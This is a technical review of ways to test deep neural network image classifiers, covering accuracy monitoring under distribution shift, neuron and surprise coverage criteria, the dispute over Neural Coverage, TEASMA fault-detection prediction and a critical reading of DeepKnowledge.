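An automatic check can show when to pay for labels. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2023) describes DAIC, a loop that works this way. An automatic checker marks each of the network's answers as right or wrong without using the correct label, and the share marked right is the predicted accuracy. People label a sample of deployment inputs only if predicted accuracy falls more than five percentage points below the accuracy measured before release, or below a required minimum of 80%. The new labels give a better estimate of accuracy and are also used to retrain the network.

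Guerriero and colleagues propose a checker, DNN-OS, that combines rules drawn from patterns in the training inputs, from the outputs of the network's last layer, and from people who know the application. In the experiment, users wrote 0, 3, 6, 8 and 9 on one form, 1, 4 and 7 on another, and 2 and 5 on a third. If the network classified a digit on the form for 2 and 5 as a 7, the checker marked the answer as wrong.

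The experiment ran for eight cycles of 1,000 digits each. From the fourth cycle on, the researchers swapped the labels 2 and 7. They call this label shift, but it is concept shift in the sense used above. Actual accuracy fell from 86% to 70%. SelfChecker, an existing checker that uses only the training data and the network, still predicted about 87% and never triggered labelling. DNN-OS predicted 68% and triggered the labelling of 500 digits, which gave an estimate of 71%. After two more rounds of labelling and retraining, actual accuracy reached 89% in the seventh cycle.

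DNN-OS succeeded because the forms carried information about the correct labels. An image that looked like a 7 but now had the label 2 arrived on the form for 2 and 5, and the mismatch exposed the error. If the researchers had swapped 4 and 7 instead, both digits would have belonged to the same form and the rule would have detected nothing. The experiment is therefore good evidence for writing down such rules wherever an application has them, but it doesn't show that the loop detects concept shift in general. DNN-OS's predictions were also about three points too low while nothing had changed. In the third cycle, its prediction of 82.5% was only 1.4 points above the trigger, so a slightly stricter setting would have led to 500 unnecessary labels.

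### When to retest

Before release, a tester should fix the batch size, how much loss of accuracy matters, and the total false-alarm rate for the whole monitoring period. A system with one monitor for inputs and another for labels can split this rate between them, for example by dividing a total of 5% into 2.5% each. If monitoring has no end date, the tester needs a sequential method. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers that filter unsafe content, where guarantees for a fixed sample size do not carry over to continuous monitoring.

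After an alarm, it makes sense to check the data pipeline first. Leest and colleagues note that a broken pipeline needs repair, whereas a change in the population may call for retraining. If the pipeline is sound, or if the repair leaves the inputs different from before, the tester should label a random sample of recent deployment inputs and measure accuracy again.

Some retests should happen even without an alarm. The tester needs to label a small random sample of new inputs at regular intervals to catch concept shift, and more often where the relation between inputs and labels is likely to change quickly. A new camera, a redesigned form or a new group of users is a reason to retest at once. A new version of the network also requires new reference scores, because the existing curve F describes the previous version.

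If the retest goes well, the tester may want to use the recent data as the new reference so that the same harmless shift does not keep triggering alarms. But repeated updates can hide a slow decline, since each month may look much like the one before. The tester should therefore also keep the original reference and compare new accuracy results with the accuracy measured at release.

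## Measuring how much of a network's behaviour a test set exercises

If a test set barely uses some part of a network, a good test result is weak evidence about deployment inputs that rely on that part. Coverage scores are meant to reveal this gap by measuring what share of a defined set of internal behaviours the test set triggers. Software engineers took the idea from testing ordinary programs and still disagree about how well it transfers.

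### From code coverage to neuron coverage

Code coverage is useful in ordinary software because a bug may be in a branch that runs only for a rare input, and tests that never enter the branch cannot reveal it. It is almost useless for a neural network, because the code performs much the same arithmetic for every input and the learned weights determine the behaviour. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) ran 15 networks on ten random test inputs each. The inputs ran every line of code in all 15, but activated at most a third of the neurons, and at most 1.5% in three large image networks.

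Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of statements. For a test set T and a threshold t, neuron coverage is

NC(T) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (number of neurons in the network).

The printed formula requires the neuron's output to exceed t for every input in T, but the paper's text and experiments require this for at least one input.

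An invented network with two inputs, a and b, and four neurons illustrates the calculation. The neurons are n₁ = max(0, a − b), n₂ = max(0, b − a), n₃ = max(0, a + b − 1) and n₄ = max(0, 1 − a − b). The tester sets t = 0 and adds three test inputs one at a time.

| Input (a, b) | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
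| (0.2, 0.5) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 100% |

With t = 0.25, the same three inputs cover only 75% of the neurons, because n₃ never exceeds 0.2. A coverage figure therefore means little without its threshold. Coverage also depends on the network. Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 and used a threshold of 0.75. They found that the 10,000 MNIST test digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks of the same family.

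### Finer criteria

Neuron coverage makes no distinction between an output of 0.3 and one of 300. DeepGauge, a set of criteria that Ma and colleagues published in 2018, takes each neuron's normal range to be the range between its lowest and highest outputs on the training data. *K-multisection coverage* divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and measures the share of all sections that at least one test input reaches. If each neuron in the invented network has a range from 0 to 1 and k = 4, the three inputs reach three sections of n₁, two of n₂, one of n₃ and two of n₄. The test set therefore reaches 8 of 16 sections, so its k-multisection coverage is 50%, although its neuron coverage is 100%.

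*Boundary coverage* counts outputs outside each neuron's normal range. Each neuron has two targets, an output below its range and an output above it. The input (1.2, 0) gives n₁ = 1.2 and leaves the other neurons within their ranges, so it covers one of the eight targets. A related criterion, strong neuron activation coverage, counts only the targets above the range.

*Surprise adequacy*, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced in 2019, scores how unfamiliar a single input is to the network. It uses the input's activation trace, the list of neuron outputs in a chosen layer. Write a(x) for the trace of input x. The likelihood-based version is

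LSA(x) = −log f(a(x)),

where f is a density estimated by placing a small bump over each training trace and adding the bumps up. An input in a region with few training traces has a low density and a high surprise. The distance-based version is

DSA(x) = (distance from a(x) to a(x₁)) / (distance from a(x₁) to a(x₂)).

Here x₁ is the training input whose trace is nearest to that of x among those in the class the network predicts for x, and x₂ is the training input whose trace is nearest to that of x₁ among those in all other classes. The score is high when x is far from its predicted class compared with the gap between classes. *Surprise coverage* turns either score into a percentage. The tester divides the range of scores into equal buckets, often 1,000, and reports the percentage that contain at least one test input. A test set with fewer inputs than buckets cannot reach 100%.

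*Importance-driven coverage* (Gerasimou et al., 2020) considers only the neurons in a layer that most influence the network's decisions. It finds them by tracing predictions backwards, groups each one's training outputs into clusters, and counts the combinations of clusters that the test set produces. With six important neurons and three clusters each, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations. DeepKnowledge also restricts its score to selected neurons, choosing those that carry over to new data.

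*Input-distribution coverage*, by Dola and colleagues, measures how much of the input distribution a test set covers, without looking inside the tested network. It uses a variational autoencoder, a separate network trained on the same training data to compress each input into a short list of numbers. It divides the range of each number into parts and measures how many combinations of parts the test inputs cover, taking a few numbers at a time because the full set of combinations is far too large. Before this measurement, a filter discards inputs that do not appear to come from the training distribution, since the autoencoder cannot compress them reliably. This is a serious limitation for a tester concerned about shift, because the filter may remove the deployment inputs that differ from the source data.

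*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes two methods that adapt other ideas from software testing. DeepCover examines how neurons in one layer affect those in the next, and DeepCT looks for combinations of active neurons within a layer.

### When a coverage score can tell a tester to stop

A tester who wants to stop adding tests when coverage is high enough needs a score f with three properties. It must never fall when tests are added, so if test set Y contains every test in X, then f(X) ≤ f(Y). It must not depend on the order in which the tests run. And it must have a known maximum, because otherwise the tester can't tell from a score of 400 how much remains to be covered.

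Every criterion described above has these properties once its settings are fixed. Each has a finite list of targets, and once a test covers a target, it stays covered regardless of which other tests run before or after. Full coverage may be impossible, though. In the invented network, no neuron can output less than 0, so no input can cover the four targets below the normal ranges, and boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%.

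These properties make a stopping rule possible but don't guarantee a good one. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) report in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* that, with a threshold of 0.2, the CIFAR-10 training images alone give 100% neuron coverage on a ResNet, a common type of image network. A tester who stopped at full coverage would therefore run no new tests.

### The dispute over Neural Coverage

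Yuan and colleagues proposed a criterion called Neural Coverage, or NLC, that has no thresholds. They argue that neuron outputs are continuous, that the neurons in a layer work together, and that a test should therefore be judged by how widely it spreads the layer's outputs. For a layer with m neurons, NLC uses the covariance of each pair of neurons, a measure of how far their outputs vary together. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, the average squared distance of its outputs from their mean. The layer's score is

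(1/m²) × the sum of |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)| over all pairs i, j,

and the network's score is the sum over its layers.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) is a critical review of NLC published at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. Its main objection is that adding tests can lower the NLC score. For a single neuron, the score is the variance of its outputs. If two tests give outputs of +10 and −10, the mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5.

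Yuan and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they update the score only when it would rise. However, this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. In the example, if +5 and −5 come last, they have no effect and the score stays at 100. If they come first, the score starts at 25 and rises only to 62.5 when +10 and −10 arrive. The update rule also doesn't fully restore the first property, because all four tests run in the second order score lower than +10 and −10 alone.

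Kim and colleagues measured the effect of image order on NLC by computing it for 20 random orderings of the same test images on three networks. The lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and between 7.46% and 10.42% below it on ImageNet. When they kept the order fixed, the score did not vary. A tester can therefore make NLC reproducible by recording the order, but small differences in score between two test sets may still reflect only the order of their images.

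NLC also has no maximum. Yuan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a score of 100% on the older criteria is misleading, because it leaves most combinations of neuron outputs untested. They advise developers to push NLC as high as they can, and suggest that exploration is nearly complete once the variance stops rising. The one-neuron example gives a reason to doubt this. After outputs of +10 and −10, any single further output between about −12.2 and +12.2 would lower the variance, so the repaired score would not change even if the test explored new behaviour.

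Two further criticisms concern the sums NLC uses. Adding up absolute covariances can give the same total for different patterns. Kim and colleagues construct one layer where neuron 1 varies with neuron 2 and neuron 2 with neuron 3, and another where only neurons 1 and 3 vary together, and both have a total of 16. They suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which is 56 for one layer and 48 for the other. But the determinant is zero whenever the test set has no more inputs than the layer has neurons, so it would need adjustment for small test sets. The sum over layers also hides information, since the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total in the review's experiments. Reporting each layer separately would avoid this, but testers would then have no single number to compare.

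The two groups agree on one use. Yuan and colleagues used different criteria to guide fuzzing, which repeatedly alters images and keeps the alterations that raise the score. With NLC as the guide, a CIFAR-10 network misclassified 8,716 of 10,000 resulting images, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 for random alterations. On ImageNet the figures were 9,975 and 6,448. Kim and colleagues call this part of the study properly designed and accept that NLC can guide a search for errors. A search needs only a signal that tells it which image to keep next, so it can do without a maximum. (Kim and Yoo also helped to invent surprise adequacy, one of the criteria that NLC outperformed, but anyone can check the arithmetic of their objection.)

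### Does a higher score mean a better test?

Pei and colleagues offered some early evidence for neuron coverage. In a network of 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared about 74 of their 84 or so active neurons, while images of two different digits shared about 46. A test set with more kinds of input should therefore cover more neurons. Their tool, DeepXplore, alters inputs until several similar networks disagree about them. When they added neuron coverage as a goal, the altered digits differed from the originals by 7% to 30% more, measured in pixels, but the search found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. A larger pixel difference doesn't show that the inputs reveal different faults, so this is modest support.

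Later studies mostly found no direct relationship between coverage and fault detection. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) took six combinations of network and dataset, drew test sets of five sizes from each, and correlated seven coverage criteria with the number of faults each set found. From these 210 comparisons, it concludes that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. Its design is stronger than most because it makes each comparison at a fixed test set size. Larger test sets cover more and find more faults, so a study that mixes sizes can find a strong correlation even if coverage adds no information beyond the number of inputs.

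Other studies asked whether coverage is related to the quality of the network. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared many networks on their original test sets. Neuron coverage had a correlation of −0.16 to −0.29 with the CLEVER score, an estimate of how much an input must change before the prediction does. Only strong neuron activation coverage on CIFAR-10 correlated positively with that score, and the correlation was weak. These results are evidence against treating high coverage as a sign of a robust network. They don't settle whether high coverage indicates a good test set, since a thorough test of a fragile network would also have high coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, also reports a weak correlation between coverage and robustness.

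*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested whether retraining a network on examples that raise coverage improves it. The researchers added such examples to the training data in stages, retrained the network each time, and found that its quality did not rise steadily with coverage. They also found that these examples did not improve the network more than examples that left coverage unchanged. This comparison is more informative than the first test, because retraining on any extra examples might help. The findings repeat an earlier result by Yan and colleagues.

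In the NLC study, sets of adversarial images scored higher than ordinary test images on several criteria. To test whether these scores reflected the power to reveal faults, Yuan and colleagues ran a control in which they added adversarial noise to 1,000 ordinary test images, keeping it too weak to change the network's predictions. If a criterion measures the power to reveal faults, these images should score above zero but below the full set of 10,000 test images. The table shows how much each set of images increased coverage beyond that of the training data, for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. CW and PGD are two attack methods.

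| Criterion | Test images | CW, causing errors | PGD, causing errors | CW, predictions unchanged | PGD, predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary coverage (percentage points) | 0 | 3.94 | 13.83 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage (buckets) | 146 | 336 | 785 | 0 | 463 |
| NLC | 1.0 | 2.4 | 22.9 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Under the CW attack, boundary coverage was nearly as high for images that caused no errors as for images that caused errors. Surprise coverage behaved similarly under PGD. These criteria seem to respond to unfamiliar inputs, whether or not the network gets them wrong. Plain neuron coverage was lower for both sets of error-causing images than for the ordinary test images.

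NLC produced the expected order throughout, but Kim and colleagues dispute that this order is correct. Noise that leaves a prediction unchanged can still push an image close to the boundary between two classes, where faults are more likely to show. To test this, they created 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 network and counted how many each test set exposed. The ordinary images exposed 44 and the perturbed images 46. This difference is too small to show that perturbed images are better, but it undermines the assumption that they are worse. The original comparison is also harder to interpret because the error-causing sets, which came from the 50,000 training images, were almost five times as large as the ordinary test set.

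A similar disagreement concerns diversity. Yuan and colleagues compared the 10,000 ordinary test images with 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images. K-multisection coverage with k = 100 rose by 8.5 percentage points for the ordinary images and 28.4 for the copies, while NLC was higher for the ordinary images. They conclude that older criteria mainly reflect the number of inputs. Kim and colleagues reply that 100 carefully chosen images can represent a test set well, and that the network may process noisy copies differently even when people see no difference. They recommend comparing criteria on deliberately inserted faults and on nested test sets, where each set contains the previous one and is therefore at least as strong.

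Given this evidence, a tester shouldn't treat 90% coverage as better assurance than 70%. The lists of covered targets can still help in choosing which inputs to label. If some deployment inputs trigger sections or boundary targets that the source test set never reached, those inputs are reasonable candidates. They aren't a random sample, though, so their error rate is not an estimate of deployment accuracy.

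### TEASMA: from a score to a fault-detection rate

A tester can measure what a score means for one network instead of assuming that its meaning is fixed. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) does this with a regression that predicts, before anyone labels the test set, what share of the network's known faults the set would reveal.

The method needs a definition of a fault. A network has no faulty line of code to point to, and a hundred misclassified images may all have the same cause. TEASMA therefore takes the training inputs that the network gets wrong, extracts their visual features with a standard image network, and clusters inputs with similar features. Each cluster counts as one fault. The fault-detection rate of a set of inputs is

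FDR = (number of clusters with at least one member in the set) / (number of clusters).

If the network has 20 clusters and the test set includes images from 15 of them, the rate is 75%. A cluster with 50 test images counts the same as a cluster with one.

TEASMA then draws many subsets of the training data, 300 at each size, and adjusts the sizes until the fault-detection rates run from below 5% to above 95%. It computes an adequacy score for every subset, which can be a coverage score or a mutation score. A mutation score measures how well the inputs distinguish the network from slightly altered copies called mutants. TEASMA fits linear, quadratic and exponential curves and a regression tree to the pairs of scores and rates, and keeps the model that fits best. For a new test set, the tester computes the same score with the same settings and uses the fitted model to predict the fault-detection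 rate. A 95% prediction interval shows how far an individual test set's actual rate is likely to be from that prediction.

Using a mutation score means choosing how to make the mutants and which formula to use. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues made mutants by altering the trained network directly, for example by shuffling a neuron's weights or switching the neuron off. In a trial on a small digit network, this took under 49 minutes, while a tool that retrains a network for every mutant took over 123 hours. Different formulas can also give very different scores for the same test set. In one of their examples, four test images and two mutants give a mutation score of 100% if exposing a mutant once is enough, but 25% if the test set must expose it separately in each of the ten classes.

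The evaluation covered eight combinations of network and image collection, including ImageNet. The relation between score and fault-detection rate was strong but often far from linear, and its shape differed widely between networks. A mutation score of 60% can therefore correspond to quite different fault-detection rates in two networks, so no published conversion table could replace fitting the relation for each network. With mutation scores, the predicted rates explained at least 94% of the variation in the actual rates (R² of 0.94 or more), and the typical error was about 9 percentage points. Distance-based surprise coverage and input-distribution coverage reached an R² of at least 0.90, but with typical errors of 17 and 18 points. Likelihood-based surprise coverage did not give accurate predictions.

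The difference in design may explain much of the apparent conflict between TEASMA's high R² and the finding that coverage is a poor indicator of faults. TEASMA deliberately mixes subsets of very different sizes, and both the adequacy score and the fault-detection rate rise with size, so part of the high R² may come from size alone. A tester can check this by fitting a second regression with the number of inputs as its only predictor, and should trust the adequacy score only if it predicts the fault-detection rate clearly better than size does.

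### What must hold for the fit to survive a shift

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues state that TEASMA assumes that the training data and the test set have similar distributions. Its prediction holds for deployment data only under two conditions.

The faults must be the same in the shifted data as in the training data, because TEASMA's list contains only mistakes that the network makes on its training data. If a road-sign network trained on summer images fails on signs half covered by snow, that fault belongs to no cluster, and a test set can reach a rate of 100% without including any snowy images. The list can be too short even without a shift. If a network fits its training data perfectly, there are no mistakes to cluster and the method cannot be used.

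The relation between score and rate must also stay the same. Writing s for the adequacy score, the condition is

q(FDR | s) = p(FDR | s),

where p now refers to test sets drawn from the source data and q to test sets drawn from the deployment data. This resembles the covariate-shift assumption, with the score in place of the input. The control experiment on weak adversarial noise gives a reason to doubt it for surprise coverage, because there 1,000 unfamiliar images that caused no new errors scored higher than 10,000 ordinary ones. If deployment images have the same effect, the fitted curve will predict too high a fault-detection rate, and the test set will look more thorough than it is. Mutation scores could rise for a similar reason, since a small change to the weights flips an uncertain prediction more easily. The prediction interval gives no protection, because its width reflects only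 the scatter among training subsets.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues did not test either condition under a severe shift. They reasoned that poor accuracy would already show the need for retraining, making an assessment of the test set pointless. But the tester sees poor accuracy only after labelling deployment inputs, and TEASMA is meant to judge a test set before anyone pays for labels. Even with labels, a tester might not be alarmed by a milder shift that lowers accuracy from 93% to 88%.

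The fault-detection rate also leaves out how often each fault occurs. Suppose a test set reveals 19 of 20 faults, and the remaining one affects blurred images. If 1% of deployment images are blurred, the missed fault can lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. If a worn lens blurs 30% of them, the fault can lower accuracy by up to 30 points. The predicted rate is 95% in both cases.

To check the fit after a shift, the tester needs labelled deployment inputs. The tester can cluster the network's mistakes on them, draw subsets, and see whether the actual fault-detection rates fall within the 95% intervals about 95% of the time. If the labelled inputs are a random sample, they also give a direct estimate of deployment accuracy without a coverage score.

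## DeepKnowledge: coverage of the neurons that carry over to new data

Most coverage criteria ignore how neurons behave on new kinds of input. Missaoui and colleagues designed DeepKnowledge to select neurons that respond to a shifted dataset much as they respond to the training data, and to measure how thoroughly a test set exercises them. The researchers call these *transfer-knowledge neurons*. They argue that such neurons apply what the network learned in training to new data, so they matter most for correct behaviour after a shift and should receive more of the testing effort.

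### The data the method needs

The tester starts with a trained network, its training data and a second dataset that differs from the training data. The second dataset needs no labels, and the tester runs the network on it without retraining. The shift can be artificial, such as added noise, or natural. Missaoui and colleagues recommend data that resemble the training data in meaning but add something new. For a pedestrian detector, they would count pictures of cyclists as source data and pictures of people partly hidden behind a car as shifted data.

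### Finding the neurons that carry over

For each input, the tester records which neuron in the whole network has the highest output, together with that output. The inputs for which a neuron comes top are its preferred inputs. The tester then divides each of these outputs by their total, so that the results add up to one:

pₖ = aₖ / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ),

where aₖ is the neuron's output for the k-th of its m preferred inputs. (If the network has random elements that make repeated runs differ, aₖ is an average.) Suppose a neuron comes top for three training images, with outputs of 5, 3 and 2. Its distribution is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If it also comes top for three shifted images, with outputs of 4, 4 and 2, its distribution there is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

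This step discards most of the network's activity. Each image counts only towards the neuron with the largest output, so a neuron that always ranks second has no preferred inputs. Outputs in different layers can also have very different scales. Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer before computing neuron coverage, but the DeepKnowledge formulas include no such rescaling, so neurons in a layer with large outputs will tend to rank first.

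The tester next compares the neuron's distribution p on the training data with its distribution q on the shifted data, using the Hellinger distance:

HD(p, q) = (1/√2) × √(the sum of (√pⱼ − √qⱼ)² over all j).

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In the example, the squared differences are about 0.0056, 0.0072 and 0, which gives a distance of about 0.08. Missaoui and colleagues interpret a small distance as a sign that what the neuron learned carries over to new data. They recommend keeping neurons with a distance above 0.01 and no higher than 0.05, so the example neuron's distance is too large. If its second distribution were (0.45, 0.35, 0.2), the distance would be 0.04, which is within the range.

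The lower limit is puzzling, because on this interpretation the neurons below 0.01 carry over best. However, it does exclude neurons that have no preferred inputs in one of the datasets. The method sets their distance to 0, which is also the value for perfect transfer.

The other condition depends on how many preferred inputs a neuron has in each dataset. A neuron is "gained" if it has more in the shifted data than in the training data, "avoided" if it has fewer, and "stable" if the numbers are equal. The researchers recommend keeping only gained neurons. The example neuron has three preferred inputs in each dataset, so it is stable and would fail this condition too.

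These counts depend on the size of the datasets. Suppose a neuron ranks first for 1% of the images in both datasets. With 60,000 training images and 800 shifted ones, it has 600 preferred inputs in the first and 8 in the second, so the method classifies it as avoided. The definitions don't correct for this, so a tester should use samples of equal size.

### Pairing images that have no counterpart

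Missaoui and colleagues adapted this comparison from *TX-Ray* (Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein, 2020), which analysed how the knowledge in a language model's neurons changes as the model learns and transfers to new tasks. Rethmeier and colleagues regard a growing number of preferred inputs as a sign that a neuron responds more generally, while Missaoui and colleagues describe these gained neurons as able to specialise in the new domain.

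The formula is also harder to apply to images than to text. In *TX-Ray*, each neuron has a distribution over tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The same token can occur in both datasets, so the formula can compare a neuron's response to "good" in one with its response to "good" in the other. In DeepKnowledge, the distribution covers whole images, and a training image normally has no counterpart in the shifted data. If every image is treated as a separate item, the distributions never overlap, and the distance is 1 for every neuron with preferred inputs in both datasets. The researchers report distances of at most about 0.25, so their program must pair the images somehow.

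They don't specify how to pair the images, although the pairing can change which neurons the method selects. In the example, the shifted values give a distance of 0.08 in the order (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) but 0.23 in the order (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). If the program pairs images by their position in the two datasets, shuffling one dataset can change the result. Sorting the values first would prevent this, but the distance would then reflect only how strongly a neuron's activity concentrates on a few images, not whether the images in the two datasets have anything in common.

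The recommended settings are also hard to satisfy together. A gained neuron has more preferred inputs in the shifted data, so if each image has at most one partner, at least one shifted image has none. For the distance to stay within 0.05, the unpaired images can account for at most 0.5% of the neuron's total output on the shifted data. If a neuron had ten preferred images, the output for one of them would have to be about a twentieth of the average or less. Yet in one experiment, 800 shifted images yielded 87 transfer-knowledge neurons, an average of at most about nine images each. The program probably ignores unpaired images or computes the distance in some other way.

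### Counting combinations of clusters

Once the tester has selected the neurons, DeepKnowledge counts combinations of clusters in the same way as importance-driven coverage, the criterion that Gerasimou, Eniser and Sen introduced in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020). The clusters come from k-means, an algorithm that gathers nearby values around a centre. To decide how many clusters a neuron needs, the tester tries several numbers and keeps the one with the highest average silhouette score. For a single output, this score is

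(E − I) / max(E, I),

where I is its average distance to the other values in its own cluster and E is its average distance to the values in the nearest other cluster. If the outputs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 and the clusters are the two obvious pairs, the value 0.1 has I = 0.1 and E = 0.75, so its score is 0.87. A score near 1 means that the clusters are clearly separate. In the experiments, neurons had between two and five clusters each.

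A combination consists of one cluster from every selected neuron. If neuron i has cᵢ clusters, n neurons have c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ combinations. A test input reaches the combination whose centres are nearest to the neurons' outputs. The transfer-knowledge coverage of a test set T is

TKC(T) = (number of combinations reached by at least one input in T) / (number of combinations).

For example, neuron A has two clusters, with centres at 0.1 and 0.9, and neuron B has three, with centres at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. There are 2 × 3 = 6 combinations of clusters, and the four test inputs below cover three of them.

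| Output of A | Output of B | Nearest centres | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 0.9 and 0.8 | 50% |

The last input makes neuron B output 5.0, which is far from every cluster centre, but the method still assigns it to the cluster around 0.8. The coverage score therefore counts an extreme output the same as an ordinary high one. This is a weakness in a method meant for shifted data, and boundary coverage avoids it by recording outputs outside the training range.

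A test set often can't reach 100% coverage, because each input covers only one combination of clusters. With just two clusters per neuron, 14 neurons have 16,384 combinations, which is more than 10,000 test inputs can cover.

### Reported counts that do not match the formula

To show how quickly the combinations multiply, Missaoui and colleagues give two pairs of numbers for ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. With 14 neurons the pair is 86 and 104, and with 73 neurons it is 11,994 and 1,934,664. Each pair is almost certainly the number of combinations reached and the total, although it looks like a range. Dividing the first number by the second gives 82.69% for 14 neurons and 0.62% for 73, which match the coverage scores that the researchers report.

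Neither total agrees with the formula. With at least two clusters per neuron, 14 neurons must have at least 16,384 combinations and 73 neurons more than 10²¹. Whole numbers from two to five also cannot multiply to 104, because 104 is divisible by 13. The count of 11,994 is also too high, because the standard CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images. If each image reaches one combination, coverage cannot exceed 10,000/1,934,664, or 0.52%.

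The program may form combinations within smaller groups of neurons, such as single layers, and add up the counts. The total would be far smaller than the full product, and one image could reach a combination in every group. But the researchers don't describe this step. A tester who applies the published formula to 73 selected neurons would get a score of practically zero for any realistic test set.

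### How the researchers chose the settings

The main experiments paired each source dataset with a shifted one: MNIST digits with Fashion-MNIST's small grey pictures of clothing, SVHN's colour photographs of house numbers with EMNIST's handwritten letters and digits, and CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes. The researchers used ResNet18 and three small image networks, LeNet1, LeNet4 and LeNet5.

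Missaoui and colleagues themselves conclude that both datasets should belong to the same broad category, which digits and clothing do not. A network trained on digits also has no correct answer for a picture of a shoe, so a small Hellinger distance on such pictures can't show that a neuron helps the network classify new data correctly.

The researchers chose the recommended settings by examining how coverage behaved. With stable neurons, the MNIST and SVHN test sets scored 100% however many candidate neurons they included. With gained neurons and distances between 0.01 and 0.05, coverage declined gradually as they included more. They preferred the gradual decline because a coverage criterion should be hard but not impossible to satisfy. That requirement is sensible, but it isn't evidence that these neurons carry over better than others. A more direct test would switch off the selected neurons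 and compare the loss of accuracy on labelled shifted data with the loss from switching off other neurons.

The share of candidate neurons greatly affects the score. The table gives average coverage over five runs for the ordinary test sets.

| Network and source data | 10% of candidates | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet4, MNIST | 75.00% | 37.39% | 10.08% | 6.43% | 0.43% |
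| LeNet5, SVHN | 70.12% | 17.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 82.69% | 38.76% | 25.57% | 13.12% | 0.62% |

A developer could report 82.69% or 0.62% for the same network and the same test images. The researchers say they select the "top" share of the candidates but don't explain how they rank them.

### Does retraining show that the neurons matter?

Missaoui and colleagues tested the importance of the transfer-knowledge neurons by retraining the network. They split each test set into 60% for measuring accuracy and 40% as a pool of extra training images. They then retrained the network with the images from the pool that activated these neurons most strongly. For comparison, they repeated this with images chosen using randomly selected neurons.

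| Network and source data | Accuracy before | After, transfer-knowledge neurons | After, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1, MNIST | 97.75% | 98.84% | 91.69% |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 98.10% | 99.04% | 98.89% |
| LeNet5, SVHN | 84.51% | 85.12% | 84.18% |
| LeNet5, CIFAR-10 | 93.05% | 99.88% | 89.94% |
| ResNet18, SVHN | 95.77% | 95.90% | 95.56% |

Images chosen through the transfer-knowledge neurons did better in every row, which supports the researchers' case. But four of the five gains were about one percentage point or less, and for LeNet5 on MNIST the advantage over random neurons was only 0.15 points. The researchers acknowledge that the gains were limited and attribute this partly to the small number of extra images.

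In the random comparison, adding genuine, correctly labelled digits lowered LeNet1's accuracy by six points, which suggests that the retraining procedure was unstable. A third version of the experiment, using adversarial images, reduced accuracy to between 7% and 20%, close to the result of guessing among ten classes. Retraining on correctly labelled adversarial images doesn't normally lower accuracy this much, so there may have been an error in the labels or the training, although the researchers call the result unsurprising.

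The reported numbers of images are also inconsistent. The researchers took 6,000 images for MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10, but 40% of a 10,000-image test set is 4,000. If some of the extra images came from the part reserved for measuring accuracy, the reported accuracy after retraining is too high. This could explain the unusually large gain on CIFAR-10, although nothing in the paper confirms it. The experiment also measured accuracy only on source data, so it can't show that the neurons matter after a shift.

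### How coverage responds to adversarial images

In another experiment, Missaoui and colleagues enlarged the original test set by 30% with adversarial images and measured how much coverage rose. They used four attack methods. With images from one of these, BIM, LeNet4's coverage rose from 37.39% to 51.11%, based on the top 20% of candidate neurons.

In the abstract, the researchers claim improvements of up to 10 percentage points over existing coverage criteria for detecting adversarial attacks, but they don't say which comparison produced that figure. Their results hardly support this as a general claim. The table shows the largest rise, in percentage points, that any of the four attacks produced.

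| Network and source data | TKC, top 20% | Neuron coverage | K-multisection coverage | Boundary coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1, MNIST | 2.1 | 0 | 14.4 | 38.0 |
| LeNet4, MNIST | 13.7 | 0 | 22.0 | 32.1 |
| LeNet5, SVHN | 1.3 | 4.6 | 17.3 | 23.8 |
| LeNet5, CIFAR-10 | 8.4 | 0.8 | 21.4 | 37.1 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 38.6 | 28.8 |

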